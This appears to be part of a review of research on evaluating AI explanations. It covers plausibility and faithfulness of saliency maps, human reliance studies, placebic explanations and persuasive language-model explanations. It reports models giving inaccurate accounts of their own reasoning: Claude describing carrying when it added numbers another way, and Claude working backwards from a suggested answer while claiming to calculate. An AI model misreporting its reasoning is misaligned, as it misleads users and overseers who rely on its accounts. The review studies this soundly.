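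Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had labelled wrongly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen, the correct one or an alternative. A group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another 46 also saw saliency maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people drew around the regions that mattered for the correct label and for the alternative.

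Without maps, people guessed that the classifier was right 73 per cent of the time, although it was right on only 34 per cent of the photographs. Maps improved their guesses by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and made them about 3 points worse when it was right. On 33 of the photographs, maps made the guesses worse. The theory's predictions for each photograph had a correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses.

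That correlation probably makes the theory look more accurate than it is, because the theory's predictions start from the first group's guesses about the same photographs, which may already resemble the second group's. Yang and colleagues got better evidence by changing parts of the theory. Its predictions became less accurate when they left out the comparison with drawings, compared maps pixel by pixel, or weighted the match in a less natural way.

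On this account, a map helps people spot a classifier's error because it differs from what they would draw for the correct answer. If a designer adjusted every map to resemble what people would draw, they would think the classifier was right even when it was wrong.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose or improve explanation methods based on how plausible their explanations are. They examine six reasons for using plausibility this way, and assume throughout that the methods are already reasonably faithful.

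Jin and colleagues agree that plausible explanations are often easier to understand, but point out that an implausible one can be clear too. If a heat map over the flower comes with text describing what it highlights, a viewer can see how the program decided, even though she wouldn't accept a flower as a reason to call something a bee. Rewarding plausibility therefore discourages other ways of making explanations clear.

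Another supposed benefit of plausibility is transparency, which Jin and colleagues equate with faithfulness. They conclude that an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility scores are independent once the explanation is fixed. This result is weaker than it seems, because the two scores could still rise and fall together across explanations, as they would if a model mostly relied on the same features as people do.

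Some data support the argument about trust. In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours in 25 scans, with a second opinion from an AI system and a heat map. They rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final grade agreed with the system's and 3.82 when it did not. Jin and colleagues still found a link after allowing for how easy each scan was, and they take it as indirect evidence that plausible maps persuade doctors. But surgeons who already agreed with the system may have rated its maps higher for that reason. If plausible maps do persuade people, they persuade them to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and one convincing explanation of a bad mistake can destroy trust in the whole system.

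Jin and colleagues also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the system is right, a person who uses plausibility to decide when to accept the system's answers cannot be more accurate than the better of the two would be alone. Suppose a doctor and a program are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and their errors are independent. If, after seeing the maps, she accepts half of the program's right answers and half of its wrong ones, and decides the rest herself, she will still be right in 80 cases. If she instead accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and only 30 per cent of its wrong ones, she will be right in about 90.

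Jin and colleagues argue that human knowledge is a sensible standard for a model's answers but not for an explanation method, which, like a microscope or an MRI scanner, has to show what is there. Judging a model's explanations against common knowledge seems natural because people judge each other's explanations that way.

Plausible explanations might also show that a model has learned sensible features. Jin and colleagues accept this when the explanation method stays the same and the model changes. But researchers usually compare several methods on one model. Choosing the most plausible method doesn't change the features that model has learned, and it may produce more misleading explanations. Among 16 methods applied to brain scans, those with higher average plausibility did produce more misleading explanations. This is partly to be expected, since a method that highlights tumours more often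 will also do so when the model is wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the methods also differed in faithfulness, so the pattern might not hold among equally faithful ones.

The last reason is that a plausible explanation suggests a correct answer. People assume this about each other's explanations, but most explanation methods are not designed in a way that makes it true. In two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found that explanations were no more plausible for correct answers than for wrong ones.

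Jin and colleagues think designers could make plausibility a sign of a correct prediction by looking for methods whose explanations are plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would pass this test perfectly without showing how the model made its predictions. Jin and colleagues therefore also require explanations to be faithful.

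### The case for measuring what people prefer

A faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't understand it. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* that tests of faithfulness leave out the people who are supposed to use explanations, while studies with users are expensive and hard to reproduce. For their project, PASTA, they collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained participants, who judged explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers.

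The participants answered six questions about the explanations. Four were about whether an explanation was consistent with how they would explain the answer themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand and whether people of different backgrounds would understand it. The other two were about how much the explanation changed when the image did. Asking several questions makes sense because an explanation can be easy to understand but implausible, such as a map that highlights a dog to explain the answer "cat". On most questions, participants preferred saliency maps to explanations that listed concepts.

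Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings, so that researchers could score new explanations without recruiting anyone. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the most common human rating on the question about how participants would explain the answer themselves. A typical participant's own ratings correlated at 0.84, although this figure is probably inflated because each participant helped to determine the most common rating. The program's correlations were only about 0.2 on the questions about ease of understanding and about changes to the image.

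The program receives the explanation and the label but not the classifier, so it would give two identical maps the same score even if one was faithful and the other came from an edge detector. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore want researchers to use it alongside tests of faithfulness. When they chose the highest-scoring method for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods, so choosing by predicted preference did not lower faithfulness in that test.

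Kazmierczak and colleagues also adjusted RISE, which hides random parts of an image to see which ones matter, so that it favoured maps with high predicted ratings. In one example, optimizing for the predicted rating alone raised it from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033, and the map highlighted regions for no apparent reason. In another, faithfulness barely changed. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the researchers warn against optimizing for preference alone. Jin and colleagues agree that plausibility can't replace faithfulness, but the two groups disagree about whether plausibility should be scored separately once faithfulness has been checked.

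### Whether more plausible explanations are more faithful

Jin and colleagues concede that training a model to have plausible explanations might improve the model. Many researchers hope it will, so they penalise a model during training when its saliency maps highlight areas outside the regions that people marked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this works. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background usually paired with the same garment, or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the models on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.

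Penalising maps that strayed off the garment made the explanations more plausible, moving up to 14 percentage points more of their weight onto the garment on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using the same human marks to hide everything except the garment during part of the training made explanations only modestly more plausible but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Hiding the shortcut gave the model less chance to learn it, while the penalty mostly changed the explanations. Hiding worked best when the shortcut was a square or a background, because it can't remove a tint that also covers the garment.

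In a form of deletion test, neither approach reliably made explanations more faithful. When the background shortcut was strongest, hiding the surroundings made one network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six explanation methods became less faithful.

In one case with coloured squares, the maps could be faithful before the special training because they highlighted the square the network relied on. After the training, they highlighted the garment much more, but the network still relied partly on other things. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training changed the explanation more than it changed the model. The images were artificial and deletion tests are imperfect, but the results still show that a more plausible map is poor evidence of a better model.

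Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, left the models alone and changed the explanation method. They tuned eight numbers that control how the method weights and blurs signals from inside a network, so that its maps resembled records of where people had looked. The cost depended on the task:

- **Image classification:** The maps became more plausible but slightly less faithful in most tests.
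- **Object detection:** The maps became both more plausible and more faithful in nearly all tests. The models had to find vehicles and people in driving scenes.

Liu and colleagues had found a likely reason before they tuned anything. They tested the record of where people looked for faithfulness, as if it were an explanation of the model. For object detection, it was more faithful than existing methods in most tests, even though the people knew nothing about how the models worked, but for classification it was less faithful. Human attention therefore seems to help when people and the model rely on similar features and the existing maps are poor. The existing maps for object detection were also noisy, so some of the improvement may have come from blurring them. Across individual images, plausibility and faithfulness were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.18.

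### Whether better models look where people look

An influential early result suggested that models do not come to rely on the same features as people as they improve. If they did, plausibility would become a better guide to faithfulness. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image classifiers with people who had played ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals the most important parts of a picture to a partner who has to recognise it. The study measured how well each classifier's saliency maps matched the players' choices, as a percentage of how well the players matched each other.

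The best-matching network, DenseNet121, reached only 38 per cent, and more accurate networks tended to match people less well. The most accurate, ConvNext, labelled 85.8 per cent of images correctly, but its match with people was 22 per cent, the same as that of a network that labelled only 63 per cent correctly. Half the networks matched people no better than a single map made by averaging all the players' choices, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture.

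Linsley and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, found the same pattern in a larger collection of networks. Agreement was highest for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to fool a model, and fell steeply among more accurate networks. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

Müller and colleagues give three possible explanations for low agreement: the network may rely on unsuitable parts of the image, the map may not accurately show which parts the network relies on, or people may be mistaken about which parts matter. Fel and colleagues and Linsley and colleagues favour the view that networks have learned different features. But Kazmierczak and colleagues found that some types of map received lower predicted ratings for larger networks, probably because of spurious marks in the background, so worse maps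 could account for part of the decline in agreement.

To separate these possibilities, Müller and colleagues had people and a network classify the same fragments of images. Both did well on rooms and landscapes but not on objects when the fragments were selected with Grad-CAM, and well on objects but not on rooms and landscapes when they were selected with another method, XRAI. People and the network performed differently on fragments that people had chosen, so the fragments that suit a person do not always suit a network.

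Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the players' choices, which made the networks more accurate and their maps more like people's. The closer match is unsurprising, since the training rewarded it. Linsley and colleagues provide better evidence that the networks themselves changed, because their networks also reacted to adversarial attacks more as people do. Human marks may therefore improve a model in some settings, but Dembinsky and colleagues' results show that we cannot assume an improvement from the maps.

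The decline may depend on how researchers measure agreement. Linsley and colleagues report that networks also became worse at predicting activity in monkeys' brains once their accuracy on a standard test passed about 70 per cent. But *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) finds that the match with brain responses keeps rising with accuracy, though more slowly among the most accurate models.

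The attention of newer models that handle both images and text also differs from people's. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that the models' attention concentrates near the edges of images, whereas the regions that people marked as important tend to be near the centre. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained four models to write captions and compared their attention with the eye movements of 49 people. Models that used an LSTM, an older type of network, to write captions reached 81 to 89 per cent of the level of agreement between people, compared with 47 to 74 per cent for models that used transformers.

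The models that matched people best had blurrier attention maps, which also changed less than people's gaze did when the task changed. Their scores were high only as percentages of human agreement, which was itself low. The average correlation between two people looking at the same picture was about 0.27 for one task and 0.25 for the other, so a model at 89 per cent of human agreement still had a correlation of less than 0.25 with people.

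## What explanations help people to predict and decide

Researchers can test what an explanation enables people to do, instead of asking them how good it seems. In some tests, people predict what a model will output. In others, they make decisions with the model's help, and the researchers record when they follow its advice. These tests take more work than collecting ratings, but the answers can be scored as right or wrong.

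### Predicting the model

Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts how it would change if the input were different. For example, a tester might ask the loan applicant whether the program would still refuse her if she paid off her car.

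Such tests are easy to spoil. LIME's explanations, for instance, include a predicted probability, so anyone who sees one can read off the model's answer for that input. If the model is accurate, people can also predict its answers without understanding it, by answering the question correctly themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against both problems by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained and by including equal numbers of right and wrong model answers. They also measured how well people predicted the model before seeing any explanations.

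In Hase and Bansal's study, 32 students made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of neural network. One kind labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students predicted 63 per cent of the outputs correctly for the reviews and 71 per cent for the census data. Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation. LIME improved predictions for the census data by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. Explanations that showed a similar example improved counterfactual predictions by 10 points, with about the same margin. No other improvement was clear. With 20 such comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked. The margins are also too wide to rule out modest benefits.

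The students rated how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. For film reviews, the chance of a correct prediction differed by between −3 and +5 percentage points for each extra point on the seven-point rating scale. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve predictions.

An accurate explanation may not help people predict a model's answer. In one case, the network had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a method called Anchor explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this answer. The test sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network labelled it negative. The students could not have predicted this from Anchor's explanation, because a word that is enough for an answer may not be necessary for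 it.

Explanations can also make people much more confident in their predictions without making the predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 per cent.

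### Relying on the model

Reliance means acting on a model's output. It is appropriate when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. An explanation can improve people's decisions without improving their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Suppose a loan officer reviews the program's decisions and either accepts or reverses each one. Without explanations, she accepts 70 per cent of the right decisions and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, she finds the program more convincing and accepts 90 per cent of the right decisions and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Both rates rise by 20 points, so whether her decisions become more accurate overall depends on how often the program is right.

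| The program's right decisions, out of 100 | Her right decisions without explanations | Her right decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 82 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 58 |

A company that tested these explanations on a mostly accurate program could report that they improve decisions, even though telling the officer to trust the program more might have worked just as well.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding plain-language explanations to an AI system's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at spotting errors.

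Some researchers record people's answers before and after they see advice, so they can measure how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, describes this approach and two others, and notes that there is little research on how valid they are in different areas. Measuring these two rates separately can reveal a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to switch to right advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. But people who saw examples were less likely to reject wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

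### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation is text that has the form of an explanation but carries no new information. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who found in the 1970s that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Placebic explanations are a useful comparison for a new explanation method. If people rate the method's explanations no higher than placebic ones, the ratings are not evidence that the method's explanations are informative.

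In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made this comparison with a task about Social Security, the American state pension. People who claim it later receive larger monthly payments for fewer years, and married couples must consider additional rules. The researchers recruited 189 people online and split them into three groups of 63. Everyone saw descriptions of imaginary people, including their marital status and how long they would live, and chose the age at which each should start claiming to receive the most money in total.

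Everyone first practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. One group received nothing else. A second group also received placebic explanations. For example, they were told that a single person should wait until 70 because claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The third group instead received informative explanations, which Shymanski and colleagues call "actionable". For the same person, the explanation was that someone with a long life should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups were then tested on ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accurate answers.

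| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group made smaller errors in the test than the placebic group, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Placebic explanations did not help. The informative group's advantage over the group without explanations is less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the size of their errors.

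Afterwards, people rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. The informative and placebic groups' satisfaction with the AI agent differed by no more than half a point. But only one of the three statements behind this score was about the explanations, while the other two were about enjoying the agent. The informative group agreed somewhat more with separate statements that the explanations had helped, but the difference could be due to chance. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but they did not find this either.

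Some of the ratings did track performance. People who made smaller errors were more likely to say that the practice had prepared them well (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and that the explanations had helped them (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error. The first two ratings seem more informative than the satisfaction ratings in Liquin and Lombrozo's study, which were unrelated to test scores, but people saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so they may simply have been reporting how well they had done.

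In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the same researchers used chess puzzles to teach two tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. When people made a wrong move in practice, an AI agent recommended the right one. A typical placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while the informative explanation for the same move was that the pawn forks the king and rook. The score for each puzzle was one divided by the square root of the number of moves times the number of seconds, so fast solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

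The informative group averaged 0.129 in the test, which is the score for solving a puzzle in three moves and 20 seconds. The placebic group averaged 0.102, equivalent to three moves in 32 seconds, and the group without explanations averaged 0.110. Only the difference between the informative and placebic groups was statistically significant. The placebic group had scored highest during practice, so its practice results did not indicate that it would score lowest in the test. The groups did not differ in satisfaction or in how much they thought the explanations had helped.

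The chess results are weaker evidence than the Social Security results. Shymanski and colleagues excluded puzzles that people did not finish, took too long over or got wrong more than ten times. This removed 163 of the 371 attempts in the test and left 70 people. If informative explanations affected how many people gave up, excluding unfinished puzzles could have distorted the comparison.

In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations, which covered a pension calculator's advice and recommended chess moves. Neither study tested attributions computed from a neural network. The researchers knew why the advice was right, so they could write explanations that were both informative and true, which may not be possible for a neural network. Saliency maps and SHAP scores are also harder to read than a sentence about someone's lifespan, and people might be better or worse at noticing when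 they contain no information. The studies show that satisfaction ratings can miss the difference between an informative explanation and a placebic one, but not how often this happens with attributions.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give supporting details with their answers, and these can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly. An imaginary language model called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some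 with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rating of the justification, right answers (1–7) | Rating of the justification, wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When no sources were given, people thought that explanations justified wrong answers just as well as right ones. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28 per cent when it included one.

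Sources increased agreement with right answers but reduced agreement with wrong ones. Since half of Theta's answers were wrong, people got about 45 per cent of questions right with a bare answer, 48 per cent with an explanation and 53 per cent with sources. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so worse ones might not have helped. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, but people who check sources may also be more careful in other ways.

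Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plan these contradictions, which affected only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

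*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation for problems that people could not easily check. The study divided 125 people who had finished high school into five groups of 25. Each person saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes reasoning text. Half of the answers were wrong, and people earned money for judging correctly which were right.

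| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Rated as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 53% | – |
| The model's reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 61% | 57% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% | 58% | 64% |
| Arguments for the answer, written afterwards | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
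| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence supports part of this conclusion. People who saw arguments for and against an answer judged more answers correctly than people who saw no explanation, and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only arguments in favour. Both differences were statistically significant after accounting for variation between people and between problems.

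The conclusion about reasoning text is harder to support. Reasoning text increased acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points but did not increase acceptance of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was about the same as with two-sided arguments. False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 42 per cent with reasoning text and 47 per cent with no explanation. Each acceptance rate in the table has a margin of about 10 points, so reasoning text may have effects that the study could not detect.

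People were most likely to say that they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they saw one-sided arguments that a different model had written afterwards. They were least likely to say so when they saw the text that the AI itself had produced on the way to its answer. People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found this reasoning text helpful and 36 per cent when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent).

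People might learn to use explanations better if they could see how often the model was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told people the correct answer after every decision. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Each person made 20 predictions, after six practice ones, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. For each task, one group of 40 saw only the model's prediction, and three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on the group.

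Explanations increased reliance, most clearly in the neutral style, but did not detectably change accuracy. The model was right in roughly 70 per cent of cases, so relying on it more should have improved accuracy a little if reliance had risen equally for right and wrong predictions. But reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. They had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but found neither effect. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because readers distrusted the exaggerated language. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

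### Understanding the task or understanding the model

Many of these studies measure whether an explanation helps people with a task, which is different from whether it helps them understand the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person might understand. For a loan, these are whether the applicant would repay, whether the program would refuse the applicant, and whether the program's decision is a mistake. If there are only two possible outcomes, anyone who knows the program's decision and whether it was mistaken also knows the right answer.

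The Social Security and chess studies tested whether people had learned the task. In the Social Security study, learning the task was almost the same as learning the model, because the calculator's answers counted as correct. The experiments with language models tested whether people could spot mistakes. Kim and colleagues say that their explanations give reasons an answer is right and need not describe how the model arrived at it. Someone who knew the population of Brazil could do well in their experiment without understanding anything about language models. The objection is therefore correct about these studies, and their results do not show whether an explanation is faithful.

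Predicting a model's outputs is a more direct test of understanding it, but people can still score well by knowing the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model as the predictor and found that one model's reasoning text also helped to predict other models' answers. Hase and Bansal reduced this problem by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. In their study too, people's ratings gave little indication of which explanations would help them, so ratings can be a poor guide in tests of predicting the model as well as in tests of doing the task.

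Chen and colleagues also prove that people can learn what a model will do from an explanation derived only from that model, but cannot use it to spot the model's mistakes unless they have some knowledge of their own. Suppose an explanation shows that the program refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode. A loan officer can recognise this as a mistake only if she already has some idea of whether postcodes affect repayment. The proof may help to explain why sources worked better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since sources give people evidence from outside the model that they can use to check its answer.

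Understanding a model better may not change people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which David Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP scores into stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the scores, but they agreed with its decisions about as often.

People need different kinds of understanding. Doctors mostly need to know what is wrong with the patient, so it is reasonable to test whether an explanation improves their diagnoses. A loan applicant needs to know what the program would do if her circumstances changed. To test the loan officer's reply, a researcher could ask the applicant whether paying off her debt or earning more would reduce her chance of refusal further. She would probably choose the debt, because the officer talked about her car. But in the table of four probabilities,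 her probability of refusal falls from 0.8 to 0.5 without the high debt and to 0.4 without the low income.

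## When a language model explains itself in words

A language model that refused the loan could also generate an explanation much like the loan officer's. It would write this explanation one word at a time, as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the refusal.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives two reasons why self-explanations tend to be convincing. Language models learn from a lot of human writing, so they learn how people usually explain things. Developers then train them further on people's ratings, which favour coherent replies. The raters can't see the model's computation, so they can't reward the model for reporting it accurately. A model that has learned from thousands of loan refusal letters will probably cite income and debt when it explains a refusal, even if another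 factor was decisive.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in", about a footballer, was plausible. Option A meant implausible and option B meant plausible. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant implausible, and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take the throws. The model seems to have chosen B because of its position, but neither explanation mentioned this.

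### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a self-explanation with what happened inside the model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method for identifying parts of a network that respond to recognisable things, such as numbers ending in 9, and tracing how these parts affect one another. Researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59.

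The model worked along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

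Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain carrying from the many explanations people have written. It had no such explanations of how to add numbers without writing out the steps, so it developed its own method during training.

The researchers' method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so some other part of the network may do something closer to carrying. But the paths they found affect the model's answers. The component for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model works out the year a journal published an article. When the researchers replaced it with the component for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

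The school method would be a good explanation for a child who wants to learn addition, and it is wrong only as an account of what the model did. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about factorials. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model retrieved 120 without multiplying anything.

A model can also describe one calculation accurately and another inaccurately. When Claude wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, the researchers found components that represented the square root of 64, as the text implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. In another version of the cosine problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the question included somebody's final answer of 4. Claude worked backwards from the 4 and reported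 a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Claude's steps led to those instead.

### Text that helps a model without describing what it does

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Reasoning text comes before the answer, and models are more accurate when they write it. This does not establish that the text shows how the model reached the answer, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain in *State over Tokens*.

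In one thought experiment, a person solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it need not show the mental work done within each interval. It could also be full of private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. A language model is in a similar position because it computes each word from the text so far, and only that text carries over to the next word.

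Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the ones before it by multiplying them in pairs and adding the results. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs every earlier number to get 42, but someone who saw only the list would not learn the rule. The program could also add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. The list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but mislead a reader.

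Text can be useful to a model without being a faithful explanation, but the argument doesn't establish how often this happens. Models learned to write from human language, so their words probably keep more of their ordinary meaning than numbers in a code would. Researchers therefore need to test how well readers understand the way a model uses its reasoning text.

### Which sentence affected which

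Three of the same researchers had already run such a test. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced a later one. They count each sentence as a step. One step affects a later step if removing it makes the model write something with a different meaning at the later point. Let *q* be the question, *T* the reasoning text before the later step, and *T∖c* the same text without an earlier step *c*. Step *c* then affects the later step if

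$$M(q,\,T)\not\approx M(q,\,T\setminus c)$$

*M* is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two resulting sentences differ in meaning. There must be at least one step between *c* and the later step, because a model missing its last sentence would write it again.

Levy and colleagues applied this definition to 30 reasoning texts, which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while each solving the same 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers removed one step at a time and had the model rewrite the later step, always choosing the most probable word so that chance could not affect the result. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

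The researchers then wrote 50 multiple-choice questions. Each one showed a problem and the reasoning text up to a target step, with four of the earlier steps marked. Only one of the four would change the target step if removed. As a hint, participants saw how the changed step would begin. The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Everyone answered all 50 questions, giving 4,000 responses.

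On average, people chose the right step 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or experience of reading such text. Accuracy was 38 per cent for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 per cent for Qwen-3's. The below-chance score for Qwen-3 suggests that something about its texts led people to the wrong step. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

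Agreement was a poor sign that people were right. At least half of the participants chose the same step on 25 of the 50 questions, and that step was correct 40 per cent of the time. (The abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible with 25 questions.) The most popular choice was also correct on 40 per cent of all 50 questions. That is more than guessing would usually produce, so people's shared reading of the texts helped a little.

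### Whether removing a sentence tests the use of its content

Removing a sentence takes away its wording as well as its content, and a model may be reacting to the wording. In one problem, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of the price. DeepSeek-R1 works out that he pays $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the participants thought this question depended on the step that calculates the reduced price of $3. The correct choice was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total cost. Those words contain no obvious information that could have led the model to doubt its arithmetic.

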